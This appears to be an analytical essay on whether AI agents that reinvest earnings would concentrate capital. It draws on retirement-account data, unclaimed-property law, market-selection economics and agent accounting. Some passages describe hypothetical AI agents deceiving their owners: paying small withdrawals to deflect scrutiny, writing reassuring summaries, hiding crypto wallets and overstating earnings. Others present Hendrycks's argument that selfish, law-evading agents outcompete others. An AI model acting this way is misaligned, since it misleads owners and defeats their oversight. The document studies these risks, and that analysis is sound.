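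*The 95% Club* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share of savers without paid advice who traded in a given year fell from 20% in 2004 to 5% in 2024. In plans administered by Vanguard, a large fund company, the share was again 5% in 2025 (*How America Saves*, 2026). The average balance reached $167,970 that year, so savers seem to have paid less attention as their money grew.

The fall is harder to interpret because much of it comes from savers choosing, or accepting, one instruction that covers their whole account. The share of Vanguard's savers with their whole account in a professionally managed portfolio rose from 9% in 2005 to 69% in 2025. Most of them hold a single target-date fund, which moves from stocks into bonds as retirement approaches, so the saver has nothing to adjust. Only 1% of these savers traded in 2025, whereas 11% to 16% of those who chose their own mix of funds traded each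 year from 2016 to 2025.

Trades also undercount attention, because people look far more often than they act. In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues used Vanguard's records of logins to retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008. From nearly 1.2 million accounts, they sampled 100,000 whose owners received no paper statements, so that logins would capture more of the owners' attention. The median owner logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one. Only 2.7% never logged in. The woman who has not looked for seven years would be unusual in this group, although people who give up paper statements may be more used to checking online.

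Wealthier investors logged in more often than poorer ones, which counts against the simplest version of the premise, at least in comparisons between people. But attention can't keep rising in proportion to capital. Even by logging in every day, the median owner would look only about 20 times as often, and a fund earning 8% a year grows 20-fold in 39 years.

The timing of the logins is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that owners will catch a failing agent. Logins dropped by 9.5% on the day after the stock market fell, and by about 4% for every 10-point rise in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the market to swing. Sicherman and colleagues call this avoidance the ostrich effect and compare much of the looking to "shaking the piggy bank". Owners who held only bonds looked more when stocks were down. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2026)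 used brokerage logins to show that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their stocks.

Very large losses do bring owners back to their accounts. Logins recovered after daily falls of more than about 3%, and many owners checked their accounts during the crash of late 2008. An agent that lost money slowly in a weak market might therefore escape notice for longer than one that lost it suddenly. But more logins do not necessarily mean better oversight, since the investors with the strongest ostrich effect traded less in falling markets and may have avoided selling in a panic.

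All of this evidence concerns people and ordinary funds. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee. How closely owners would try to watch an AI agent is difficult to guess. They might watch an unfamiliar agent more closely than they would a pension fund, or less closely because it writes convenient summaries.

### Dividend reinvestment plans and accumulating shares

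Standing instructions to reinvest are much older than AI agents. A dividend reinvestment plan uses each dividend to buy more shares in the company that paid it. Some investment funds offer both distributing shares, which pay the fund's income out to the investor, and accumulating shares, which keep it inside the fund.

Suppose an investor has 1,000 fund shares worth $100 each, and each earns $3 in dividends. With a reinvestment plan, the $3,000 buys her 30 more shares, and the purchase appears on her statement. With accumulating shares, she still has 1,000, each worth $3 more than if the fund had paid the income out. Her wealth before tax is the same either way, but only the plan gives her a payment she could notice and decide to keep. To get income from the accumulating shares, she would have to sell some or switch to the distributing kind.

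Neither arrangement makes her money harder to reach, since she can sell whenever the market is open, and each does only one narrow thing. A quarterly reinvestment plan makes 120 purchases of the same share over 30 years, and she can understand all of them by reading one sentence. Telling an AI agent to "reinvest all income" sounds the same but hands over far more decisions, because the agent could buy anything that anyone will sell it.

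### Unclaimed-property law as a test of inattention

American law already has a test for whether an owner has stopped paying attention. If she shows no interest in her property for a set period, often three or five years, whoever holds it must turn it over to the state, which keeps it for her or her heirs to claim. The Uniform Law Commission notes in *The Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act (2016)* that every state has such a law, and that these laws apply to businesses, nonprofit organisations, government bodies and individuals who hold other people's property.

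COST's *The Best and Worst of State Unclaimed Property Laws* (2013) put the total unclaimed property held by states at more than $40 billion, up from $22.8 billion a decade earlier, and estimated that it supplied 16% of Delaware's general revenue that year. Long neglect can legally move control of property from the holder to the government, so an agent that kept growing capital its owner had forgotten could lose it to the state.

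However, the test is easy to pass by accident. Under a Delaware rule on dividend reinvestment accounts, reproduced by Counsel Stack, an owner shows interest in her shares if the company mails her annual tax form and the postal service doesn't return it. An owner who throws the envelope away unopened every year therefore still counts as having shown interest. The rule protects people who meant to leave their dividends alone, but it is a poor measure of attention because an unreturned form mostly shows that the address still works.

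Colorado applies a stricter test when someone other than the holder or its representative contacts the owner. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes (*C.R.S. Section 38-13-210*), the message counts as a sign of the owner's interest only if a record of it shows that she knew of her right to the property. Whether she knew is a better test than whether mail reaches her, and it matters more once software can act in her name. If the woman's agent logs in to her brokerage every morning with her password, the brokerage's records will look as if she checks the account herself.

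### Three measures that would say more

A useful measure should detect neglect without flagging owners who chose a simple instruction and still want it. One candidate is the time since the owner last decided whether to spend the earnings. This is easy to calculate if the agent records her decisions, but it doesn't depend on the size of the fund, and a $20 withdrawal could reset it.

Another measure is the share of reinvested money that is covered by an owner's recent choice. Suppose ten owners have agents that reinvest a total of $1 million this year. Nine of them reinvest $10,000 each and have confirmed their instructions within the past two years, while the tenth reinvests $910,000 and hasn't looked at the instructions for a decade. Although 90% of the owners have made a recent choice, those choices cover only 9% of the money.

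Real accounts show a gap of this kind. About a quarter of Vanguard's savers could withdraw their money in 2025 because they had left the employer. Of these, 83% kept it in a retirement account and 17% did not, but savers took only 3% of the available assets in cash. Counting people would therefore make spending look several times as common as counting dollars does.

The coverage measure could reach 100% if owners merely ticked a box once a year without thinking. A third measure therefore tests what owners know. Before they look at the account, an investigator would ask them roughly how much they hold, what it is invested in and how they would stop the reinvestment. The investigator would then compare their answers with the bank's or broker's records, since the agent's own summary might be wrong.

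| Measure | Result for the woman's fund | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money per hour of review | No hours in seven years | Ignores how simple the instruction is |
| Time since last spending choice | At least seven years | A trivial withdrawal resets it |
| Share of this year's reinvested money covered by a choice in the past two years | 0% | Ticking a box every year makes it 100% |
| Owner's estimate of the balance | About $583,000 if she remembers what she last saw, which is 42% too low | She could know the balance and never have thought of spending it |

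If an investigator could collect only one of these measures across many owners, coverage would be the most useful, because it is in money and can be added up. A sample of the owners should also take a knowledge test. Low coverage would still show only that nobody had looked recently, and combining it with how much the agents retain would be a separate step.

### Whether an aligned agent would pay when asked

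An owner who never checks on her capital may still have lost none of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that people will go on owning capital after their wages disappear, and that AI can invest it for them. An owner can compete just as hard by letting AI systems earn as much as possible with "0 oversight" while she keeps ownership of the proceeds. If her agent is aligned, meaning that it does what she wants, it will send her the money when she asks.

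The reply is a good answer to the strong claim that owners could no longer redirect their money. It also answers part of the worry about complexity, because the woman can ask for $50,000 without understanding any of the thousands of decisions she would need to understand to audit her agent.

Retirement accounts suggest that people who ignore their investments can still get at the money when they need it. Vanguard reports that only 5% of unadvised savers traded in 2025, while 6% of savers whose plans allowed hardship withdrawals made one and 13% of savers whose plans offered loans had one outstanding. But employers, fund companies and courts back those accounts and honour savers' requests. An agent that held assets outside such institutions might not honour its owner's requests.

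*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a case in which the reply fails. Imperfectly aligned AI systems might make more and more decisions about production and consumption on people's behalf and represent their interests badly. The paper also raises the possibility that people will come to prefer AI systems that play down unwelcome facts. An owner who hears every year that all is well has little reason to ask for anything. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, because the pressures they describe act on whole economies and states.

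An owner can test her agent by ordering a withdrawal without warning. She might ask for $50,000, then note how many days the money takes to arrive and how much the agent lost by selling assets to raise it. Passing this test proves little about whether the agent could raise a larger sum. If it holds $60,000 in cash and has put the other $940,000 into ten-year private loans, it will pay the $50,000 the same day but be unable to raise $500,000 for years, except at a heavy loss. The agent could have reached this position without disobeying her, since she told it only to reinvest. An agent whose goals conflicted with hers could also pay a small sum promptly to discourage her from looking further.

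She should therefore also ask what it would cost to withdraw half the fund within a month, and have someone independent of the agent check the answer against the loan contracts.

The reply also depends on her asking. If she forgets the fund, or dies and her heirs don't know about it, a perfectly obedient agent will keep buying assets, and the weak claim that nobody is looking will be true. An agent that served her interests as well as her instructions would raise the subject itself. She could also instruct the agent to reinvest everything for three years, then keep new earnings in cash until she answers. Her silence would then stop the reinvestment of new earnings, but not the growth of existing investments. If she took a year to reply, the delay would cost her at most about $6,400, the 8% she could have earned on $80,000.

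## Testing whether selection favours agents that accumulate

Capital can shift in three ways towards agents that accumulate. The woman's fund grows as a share of the capital she and her neighbour hold because he withdraws half his earnings and she withdraws nothing. If he noticed how large her fund had become and moved his money to her agent, the agent would gain capital because an owner chose it. And if her agent used some of its earnings to fund a second agent with the same instruction, there would be two agents reinvesting everything instead of one.

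Economists have studied market selection, the shift in wealth shares between investors, for almost a century and have proved a good deal about it under strict assumptions. Work on owners' choices between agents, and on agents that fund copies of themselves, contains more argument than evidence.

### Ramsey's conjecture about patient savers

Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by guessing that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy in which nobody can borrow. In the only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

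The return a household needs before it will save measures its impatience. Suppose one household needs 4% a year and another needs 6%, and capital earns 7% after depreciation. Both save, and the extra capital pushes the return down. Once the return falls below 6%, the less patient household starts to spend its capital. The more patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 4%, and in the end the less patient household has only its wages.

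In the steady state, the patient household consumes its wages and everything its capital earns, so its retention ratio is zero. It came to own the capital by saving more than the others along the way, and it stopped accumulating once more capital was no longer worth the wait. An agent told to reinvest everything would keep accumulating, and in an economy with falling returns it could end up with all the capital and almost no income from it.

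Becker's proof covers only an economy that has already reached a steady state. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) examines how an economy gets there. When time moves in steps, such as years, there are known examples in which impatient households regain some capital again and again, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. The paper proves that these cases cannot occur when time runs continuously, and that the most patient household eventually owns all the capital and keeps it. The proof does not establish how long this takes, but in the earlier growth arithmetic a pool with 1% of all capital needed 122 years just to match a rival that paid out half its earnings.

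The losers in Becker's model still have their wages. According to Mitra and Sorger, Truman Bewley found in 1982 that without the model's ban on borrowing, all but the most patient households end up consuming nothing. Full automation could have a similar effect by leaving the losers without wages.

### Kelly's rule and the value of good predictions

The households in these models know what capital will earn at every future date. Investors don't, so their shares also depend on how well they predict. Under the Kelly rule for choosing how much to stake, an investor who can bet on every possible outcome should divide her money among the outcomes in proportion to how likely she thinks each one is. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) describe this rule by saying that an agent should "bet its beliefs".

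Suppose each year has a 60% chance of being wet and a 40% chance of being dry. One asset pays out only in wet years and another only in dry years. Two agents have $100 each. The accurate agent puts $60 on wet and $40 on dry, while the other believes the chances are even and puts $50 on each. If the year is wet, the agents divide the $200 in proportion to their bets on wet, so the accurate agent gets $109 and the other gets $91. If the year is dry, the accurate agent gets $89 and the other gets $111.

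Wet years are more common, so the accurate agent pulls ahead. Its average gain on the other is

0.6 × ln(60/50) + 0.4 × ln(40/50) = 0.020,

or about 2% a year. After a century with the usual mix of wet and dry years, it has about 88% of the money.

The same calculation gives each agent an error cost, the growth it loses because its bets don't match the true chances:

0.6 × ln(0.6 / share bet on wet) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / share bet on dry)

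Mathematicians call this quantity relative entropy. It is zero when an agent bets 60% on wet and 40% on dry, and increases as the bets move away from those figures. An agent that bets nothing on dry loses everything in the first dry year, however much it has accumulated.

Zhitlukhin (2020), in *A continuous-time asset market game with short-lived assets*, studied a market in which investors' purchases set the prices and investors can also hold cash. An agent can follow the best strategy in this market if it knows the probability of each payoff and the total wealth in the market, even if it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. If just one investor follows this strategy, the share of wealth held by investors with essentially different strategies shrinks towards zero.

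### How wrong a frugal agent can be

Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and market behavior*, compared investors who save by the same rule and found that those who follow the Kelly rule eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows it, the most prosperous investors are not necessarily the best predictors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately drive out the rest.

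Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, combined the two influences and proved that, if investors can trade on every possible event, patience and beliefs alone determine who survives, meaning whose share doesn't shrink to nothing. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival, roughly because investors who choose their own saving can make up for cautious investments by saving more. A patient investor can also predict worse than an impatient one and still survive.

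An agent that spends less than its rival can invest somewhat worse and still gain share of their combined wealth. Suppose an accurate agent spends 4% of its wealth each year, as the AI entity in Korinek and Lockwood's tax model does, and reinvests the rest. The spending lowers its continuously compounded growth by about 4.1 percentage points a year, since −ln 0.96 = 0.0408. A rival that spends nothing grows faster by those 4.1 points if it invests equally well, and it loses share if its long-run growth before spending is more than about 4.1 points lower.

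The table applies this to the wet and dry years. The accurate agent bets 60% on wet and spends 4% of its wealth, and the frugal agent spends nothing.

| Frugal agent's bet on wet | Growth it loses through errors | Its yearly gain on the accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | +4.1 points |
| 55% | 0.5 points | +3.6 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | +2.1 points |
| 45% | 4.5 points | −0.4 points |
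| 40% | 8.1 points | −4.0 points |

The frugal agent can ignore that wet years are more common and still gain share. It starts to lose share only when its bet on wet falls below about 46%. An agent that accumulates can therefore gain share despite moderate errors in its bets, but not despite large ones.

Volatility can do the same damage as bad predictions. If the spending agent earns a steady 8%, it grows by about 3.7% a year after spending. A frugal agent that pays nothing out and alternates between gaining 43% and losing 27% also averages 8%, but it grows by only 2.2% a year, so it loses share to the spending agent.

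These results concern investors, but an agent's share of capital can move differently from its owner's. If the neighbour puts his withdrawals into another fund instead of spending them, he stays as rich as if he had left the money with his agent, but the agent has less to manage. Whether an agent retains capital therefore affects which agent holds it, even when nobody spends anything.

### Which learning agents survive

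An AI agent would have to learn the chances of wet and dry years from experience. Easley and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible descriptions of the market and shifts its money towards those that best fit the results. A no-regret learner works without such a list, adjusting its bets after every result so that its average growth approaches that of the best fixed division of money, which an investor could identify only with hindsight. Its regret is the total growth it has missed compared with that division.

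The difference in regret determines how two agents' wealth compares:

A's wealth / B's wealth = starting ratio × e^(B's regret − A's regret)

To survive, an agent has to keep its total regret within a fixed amount of every competitor's. An agent whose average regret per round approaches zero can still disappear. The best no-regret methods have total regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while a Bayesian learner whose candidate models include the correct one has total regret that stays constant on average. If the gap after T rounds is ln T, the no-regret learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls to 1/T of its starting value, which is 1% after 100 rounds and 0.1% after 1,000.

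Bayesian learners are fragile, however. If the list leaves out the correct description, the learner settles on the closest wrong one and loses a steady amount every round. Even a tiny error makes it vanish in competition with any no-regret learner. Small random errors in how it updates its beliefs have the same effect. Easley and colleagues suggest two compromises. An agent can keep a little weight on descriptions that look wrong, in case the market changes, or simulate a no-regret strategy alongside its own and switch if its own falls too far behind.

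Easley and colleagues assume that all the agents reinvest the same share of their wealth. If the perfect Bayesian spends 4% a year and the no-regret learner spends nothing, the result reverses, because spending lowers the Bayesian's growth by 4.1 points every year while the learner's disadvantage grows more and more slowly. With one round a year and a gap of ln T, the learner falls further behind for about 25 years, then starts to catch up, and draws level after about 117 years. Spending less can make up for slow learning, given enough time, but it makes up for a permanent error only if the error lowers growth by less than 4.1 points a year.

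Even a gain of 4.1 points a year takes 17 years to double one agent's capital relative to another's. Owners will probably replace their AI agents many times in that period. But the account and the standing instruction to reinvest could last long enough for market selection to matter, because each new agent would take them over.

### What changes outside ideal markets

These proofs assume complete markets, in which some combination of assets pays off for each possible outcome, and investors who ignore their own effect on prices. The second assumption is reasonable for a $1 million fund but odd for an agent that ends up with nearly all the wealth. Easley and colleagues also assume that probabilities never change. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys models in which investors live forever and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

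Blume and Easley showed that their 2006 result can fail in incomplete markets, where attitudes to risk can affect who survives. Suppose an agent wrongly expects a crash. In a complete market, it would buy insurance from better-informed agents and lose money on the premiums every year. If nobody sells that insurance, the agent might save more as a precaution instead, and its mistake would then increase its share of wealth. Many assets an AI agent could buy, such as private loans and small companies, carry risks that nobody will insure.

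Attitudes to risk also affect survival once the economy is growing. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, found that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy, other things being equal. The argument about AI agents usually assumes rapid growth, so an agent that retained everything but invested cautiously could lose to one that took more risk.

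Muraviev counts an investor as surviving only if its consumption remains a positive share of total consumption. The woman's agent would not survive by that definition, however rich it became, because it never buys anything for anyone to consume. The definition suits a theory about people, who save to spend eventually, but the argument about AI agents concerns wealth that may never be spent on consumption.

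Even in complete markets, patience and good predictions may not be enough for an investor to survive. In further work on asset prices, Blume and Easley showed that the survival conditions in the 1992, 2000 and 2006 papers are necessary but not sufficient.

### Whether owners will pool money under agents devoted to returns

Investors can reverse the effect of retaining earnings by moving their money. Suppose two agents manage $1 million each. One earns 8% in a year and keeps it all, so it ends with $1.08 million. The other earns 10% and pays out half, so it ends with $1.05 million. If new investors then give the second agent $50,000, it has $1.10 million, more than the first.

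Milton Friedman made a similar point about firms in 1953. He argued that businesses that maximise returns gain the resources to expand, while others shrink unless someone adds money from outside. Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that economists who rely on this process should model it instead of assuming its result. Blume and Easley modelled it in 2002 for firms that invest out of retained earnings. Only the profit-maximising firms survived, but the resulting economy was inefficient, so Koopmans's concern was justified. Selection among AI agents could likewise reward successful investment without producing an economy that serves people well.

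*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that investors could end up concentrating their money under a few agents. Part of the profit from information now goes to people who are good at finding and interpreting it. If AI lets everyone analyse all public information, that skill will no longer be scarce, and the profit will go to whoever has enough capital to act on the information. Larger pools of capital would then earn higher returns, which would attract more money and make them larger still. Investors might find that their best strategy is to pool as much capital as possible and hand it to a few agents, human or AI, that care only about returns. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity" and expect it to favour unsafe agents, because any agent that came to dominate would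 have had to set safety aside to do so.

This is a prediction, and there is little evidence for its main step. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that whether larger pools of capital earn more has been an open question, with small hedge funds sometimes beating large ones. Trammell's guess that AI will make it easier to buy a share of the whole economy also counts against the prediction, since small investors could then earn nearly the same return without joining a large pool.

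Even if investors pool their money, they won't necessarily favour agents that retain profits. An agent could manage half the world's capital and send every dollar of profit to its owners each month. Pooling makes agents larger through contributed capital, so a large balance would be weak evidence that an agent retains its earnings.

Some owners will insist on payouts. A retiree who lives on her savings will leave an agent that never pays her, unless she can turn part of her stake into cash another way. If she redeems it from the fund, the agent has to give up capital, but if she sells it to another investor, as people sell shares in a company, the agent keeps everything. Owners who want to spend therefore do little to limit how much an agent accumulates when stakes in it are easy to trade.

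Owners who choose agents by their returns might also choose badly. Blume and Easley discuss a 1990 model by DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann in which rational investors trade with people who act on meaningless information. The misinformed investors can have higher expected returns than the rational ones, but this doesn't determine whether they will survive. Owners might give an agent more money because it has taken large risks that have not yet led to losses.

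### Why hoarders may outlast agents that pay their owners

Agents that retain their earnings may become more common simply because others fail. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms face uncertain profits. A firm that maximises the expected value of future dividends to its owners will almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever. The survivors attract investment, and if new firms are varied enough, almost all the firms left after a long time will be ones that did not maximise this value.

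For example, an agent might run a business with $100,000 in reserve and each year have a 60% chance of gaining $20,000 and a 40% chance of losing $20,000. If it keeps every gain, it has an 87% chance of never running out of money. If it pays out everything above $100,000, it is certain to run out eventually, after 74 years on average. By then it has paid its owner nearly $400,000 on average, while the owner of the agent that kept everything has received nothing.

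Someone who surveyed these businesses after several centuries would find mostly hoarders, but this wouldn't show that hoarding had served owners better or that owners had preferred it. The result also depends on nobody rescuing a business that runs out of money, and an owner who has received $400,000 could easily put $100,000 back in.

### Copying the agent as well as growing its capital

An agent's design can spread even if the agent's capital doesn't grow. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI agents because they meet its basic conditions: they vary, new versions resemble the old ones, and some spread more than others. Companies will adapt agents to different jobs, copy those that work and abandon the rest. An AI generation could take minutes, so selection could happen much faster than in animals, where it takes thousands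 of years.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish agents, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for people, even if nobody designs them that way. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second kind will usually get better results. Competitors then adopt the second kind or fall behind. As agents prove reliable, companies stop checking their work and give them access to bank accounts and the power to hire staff. Even if some developers build agents that care about people, Hendrycks expects less scrupulous agents to outcompete them.

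One objection is that people still choose which agents to copy. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, although docility would not have helped wild cattle, and owners could likewise copy only the agents that pay them when asked. Hendrycks answers that competition leaves companies little room to be choosy and that successful agents will deceive the people who choose. How well owners can select agents depends on what they can see. An owner may never learn that her agent broke the law, but she will notice if the $50,000 she asked for does not arrive. If owners do ask for money, willingness to pay is therefore one of the easier traits for them to select.

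Blume and Easley, who coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis", warned in 2008 that the analogy with biology becomes unclear when one looks for a market counterpart to genetic inheritance. This objection is weaker against Hendrycks than against older theories about firms, because copying a program carries over its code, though the copy has no money unless someone provides it.

Copying may also weaken market selection. Blume and Easley point out that people in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, may learn from one another faster than trading moves wealth between them. In well-developed financial markets, wealth may move faster than people learn. AI agents could learn from one another quickly even in those markets. The accurate agent in the example above needs about 34 years to double its wealth relative to its rival's, but the rival's owner could copy its program in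 a day. Copying would remove differences in accuracy but not in spending.

Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as inevitable. He recommends designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He also imagines a world where one trustworthy developer supplies nearly all the agents, leaving competition little chance to distort them, but he considers such a world highly improbable.

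Most of Hendrycks's argument is about companies copying designs that work for them. For agents that pay for their own copies, the question is instead whether copying increases the capital they control. If the woman's agent splits her $1 million among ten copies and each earns 8%, the total grows no faster than before. If each agent costs $2,000 a year to run, the total grows by 6% a year, compared with 7.8% under a single agent. Copying pays only if the new agents find opportunities that the original could not use.

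Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated agents that inherit, with small random changes, a rule about how much money to keep in reserve before funding a copy. When income was high, lineages that kept low reserves reproduced about 50% faster than those that kept high ones, with 0.0294 births a day against 0.0198. The high-reserve lineages did not survive better in lean periods, when they had 0.0088 deaths a day against 0.0066. Yet the average required reserve rose in later generations, though the last generations had few agents. The simulated income was ten times what the agents needed to cover their costs, so the results may not hold when money is scarce.

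### Reserves, returns or copies

Selection most clearly favours agents that earn high returns. Higher returns raise an agent's share through growth and also attract owners' money. Retention adds to this advantage but cannot replace it. An agent that keeps everything gains about 4.1 points of annual growth over a rival that spends 4% of its wealth a year, which is enough to offset moderate errors but not bad ones.

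The case for reserves is weaker. An agent that keeps a fifth of its fund in cash earning nothing, and the rest in assets earning 8%, grows by only 6.4% a year. Holding cash helps if it keeps losses from ruining the agent, or if it lowers volatility enough to raise long-run growth. Otherwise, agents that keep less cash will outgrow this one.

Selection for copies favours whichever agents reproduce fastest, and these may each hold very little. They could outnumber every other kind of agent while controlling a small share of the capital. A count of agents is therefore poor evidence that accumulating agents gain economic share.

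The claim that selection favours agents that accumulate holds best for agents that earn about as much as their rivals, reinvest what they earn and have owners who don't interfere for decades. Over a few years, differences in returns and new deposits will usually matter more than reinvestment. An agent's balance might double because it earned a great deal, because it paid nothing out or because new investors joined, and a researcher would need its accounts to tell which.

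## Computing reinvestment and retained earnings from an agent's accounts

Suppose a translator lets an AI agent run his online translation business. The agent finds customers, does the work, collects the money and pays the bills. It starts the year with $100,000, all of which the translator put in, and ends it with $147,000. The ledger shows where the growth came from.

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
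| Opening assets, all contributed | $100,000 |
| New money from the owner | +$20,000 |
| Revenue | +$60,000 |
| Operating costs | −$30,000 |
| Distributions | −$3,000 |
| Closing assets | $147,000 |

Five steps turn these lines into measures of accumulation.

1. Add up every account the agent can spend from. This one started with $50,000 at a bank, $40,000 in an investment fund at a broker and $10,000 in a crypto wallet.
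2. Separate contributed capital from earnings. The translator's $20,000 raised the balance, but the agent didn't earn it.
3. Subtract operating costs, including taxes, from revenue. This leaves earnings of $30,000.
4. Record distributions. The translator received $3,000, so the agent kept $27,000.
5. Compute the ratios.

The retention ratio is the share of earnings that the agent kept:

(30,000 − 3,000) / 30,000 = 90%

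Retained earnings as a share of closing capital:

27,000 / 147,000 = 18%

The share of the year's growth that earnings supplied:

27,000 / (147,000 − 100,000) = 57%

Growth net of contributions:

(147,000 − 100,000 − 20,000) / 100,000 = 27%

The last figure matches the earlier formula for a pool's growth, since the agent earned 30% on its opening capital and kept 90% of that, which gives 27%. Calculating growth from the balance alone would have given 47%.

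### Which accounts to include

During the year, the agent moved $25,000 of spare cash from the bank to the broker without buying anything. On the bank statement alone, $28,000 of the $30,000 in earnings appears to have left, which gives a retention ratio of 7%. The broker balance rose from $40,000 to $65,000, which looks like a deposit by the translator. The transfer cancels out only when the two accounts are added together.

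Payments between copies of an agent cause a similar problem. If one copy pays another $15,000 for proofreading, both revenue and costs rise by $15,000. Earnings stay the same, but the business looks 25% larger than it is.

Some brokers now separate the money an agent manages from the rest of its owner's money. According to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), customers of Robinhood, an American brokerage, can open a separate trading account for an AI agent, which can access only the money they deposit there. However, the agent may control money elsewhere. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can start using a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, without showing identification. An agent could therefore open a wallet without its owner's knowledge.

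If the translator's agent sent $10,000 to such a wallet, his accountant would have to guess what the payment was for. Recording it as a cost would lower the retention ratio to 85%, and recording it as a distribution would lower it to 57%. The correct ratio would still be 90%, because the agent would still control the money.

### Contributions, loans and bills the owner pays

An owner's deposit and a customer's payment can look identical in a bank balance. If the accountant counted the translator's $20,000 as revenue, earnings would seem to have supplied all of the year's growth.

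This mistake is especially easy to make with agents whose projects raise money by selling crypto tokens to the public. The proceeds are contributed capital, like the proceeds of a share sale. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined AI investment agents that trade crypto tokens and found that some treasuries' largest holdings included the project's own token. Companies subtract shares they have bought back from their equity, and a careful accountant would leave out an agent's own tokens for the same reason. Otherwise, a project could appear to grow richer by bidding up the price of its own token.

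The ratios should use capital, meaning assets minus debts, because borrowed money raises assets but is neither contributed nor earned. If the agent took out a $50,000 loan on the last day of the year, its assets would rise to $197,000, but its capital would still be $147,000.

A loan can also pay for a distribution. If the agent borrowed $30,000 and sent it all to the translator, its assets would again be $147,000, but it would have distributed $33,000 against earnings of $30,000. The retention ratio would be −10%, and capital would fall to $117,000.

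Owners sometimes contribute without making a deposit. If the translator pays the agent's $4,000 subscription to an AI company with his own credit card, the agent's true costs are $34,000, its true earnings are $26,000, and he has contributed $24,000 instead of $20,000. Leaving such bills out makes an agent look more profitable than it is, and the omission may be common while people pay for AI subscriptions themselves.

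### Reinvestment that looks like a cost

Suppose that $18,000 of the agent's $30,000 in costs went on taxes, payment fees and the computing time it needed for customers' orders. It spent the other $12,000 on new software tools and on copies of itself that will translate into languages the business doesn't yet offer. The $12,000 should bring in more revenue in later years, so it is reinvestment. Taking it out of costs gives

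earnings = 60,000 − 18,000 = 42,000

retention ratio = (42,000 − 3,000) / 42,000 = 93%.

The correction hardly changes the retention ratio, but it raises reinvestment from zero to $12,000, or 29% of the agent's earnings. The original ledger shows no reinvestment because the agent left the other $27,000 in cash. If the tools and copies count as assets at cost, closing capital rises to $159,000.

They will not last forever, though. If they become useless after three years, a third of the $12,000 should count as a cost each year. Earnings for the first year would then be $38,000 and the retention ratio 92%.

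An agent that reinvests everything this way can look as if it earns nothing. Suppose the translator's agent took in the same $60,000, spent $30,000 on running the business and $30,000 on copies, and paid him nothing. If all $60,000 is recorded as costs, earnings are zero and the retention ratio is undefined. If the copies are recorded as reinvestment, the agent earned $30,000 and kept all of it. A researcher who relied on reported profits to find agents that accumulate capital would miss this one.

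An accountant can separate running costs from reinvestment by asking how this year's revenue would change without the spending. Computing time for existing orders is a running cost, because revenue would fall at once if the agent stopped buying it. Building copies for new languages is reinvestment, because this year's revenue would stay the same without it. Replacing a tool that has stopped working is also a running cost, since the business needs the tool to maintain its current revenue.

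Computing reinvestment from an agent's accounts requires knowing what each payment was for. In the system Xu proposes, agents would bid for computing time from their own wallets, with money earned from their services. An outsider who saw the payment couldn't tell whether the computing time had served existing customers or trained a new copy of the agent. Ordinary company accounts can also obscure reinvestment, because American companies generally have to record research spending as an expense in the year they spend it.

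An agent can also overstate its earnings by labelling ordinary computing bills as investment, and its owner might leave more money with it as a result.

### Gains the agent has not yet taken

The ledger records the investment fund at the $40,000 it cost. If the fund's price has risen to $50,000, the agent has an unrealised gain of $10,000, which is realised only when the agent sells the fund.

Counting unrealised gains as earnings pushes the retention ratio towards 100% whenever prices rise, because an agent can't send its owner those gains without first selling something or borrowing. The gains may also disappear next year. But if the agent in charge of the woman's fund bought only shares that pay no dividends and never sold any, leaving out unrealised gains would show no earnings in nine years during which her money doubled. The accountant should calculate the ratios both ways and report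 the results side by side.

Yu and colleagues calculate realised and unrealised gains from the daily balances of crypto wallets, assuming that an agent sells its oldest tokens first. If an agent buys 100 tokens at $10 each and another 100 at $20, then sells 150 at $30, the sale brings in $4,500. The oldest 150 tokens cost $2,000, so the realised gain is $2,500. The remaining 50 cost $1,000, and if the price falls to $12 they are worth $600, an unrealised loss of $400. The total gain is $2,100.

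This method treats any increase in a day's balance as a purchase. If someone gave the agent the first 100 tokens, the calculation would record a $1,000 purchase instead of a $1,000 gift. It also omits tokens bought and sold within the same day, because it uses only the day's net change.

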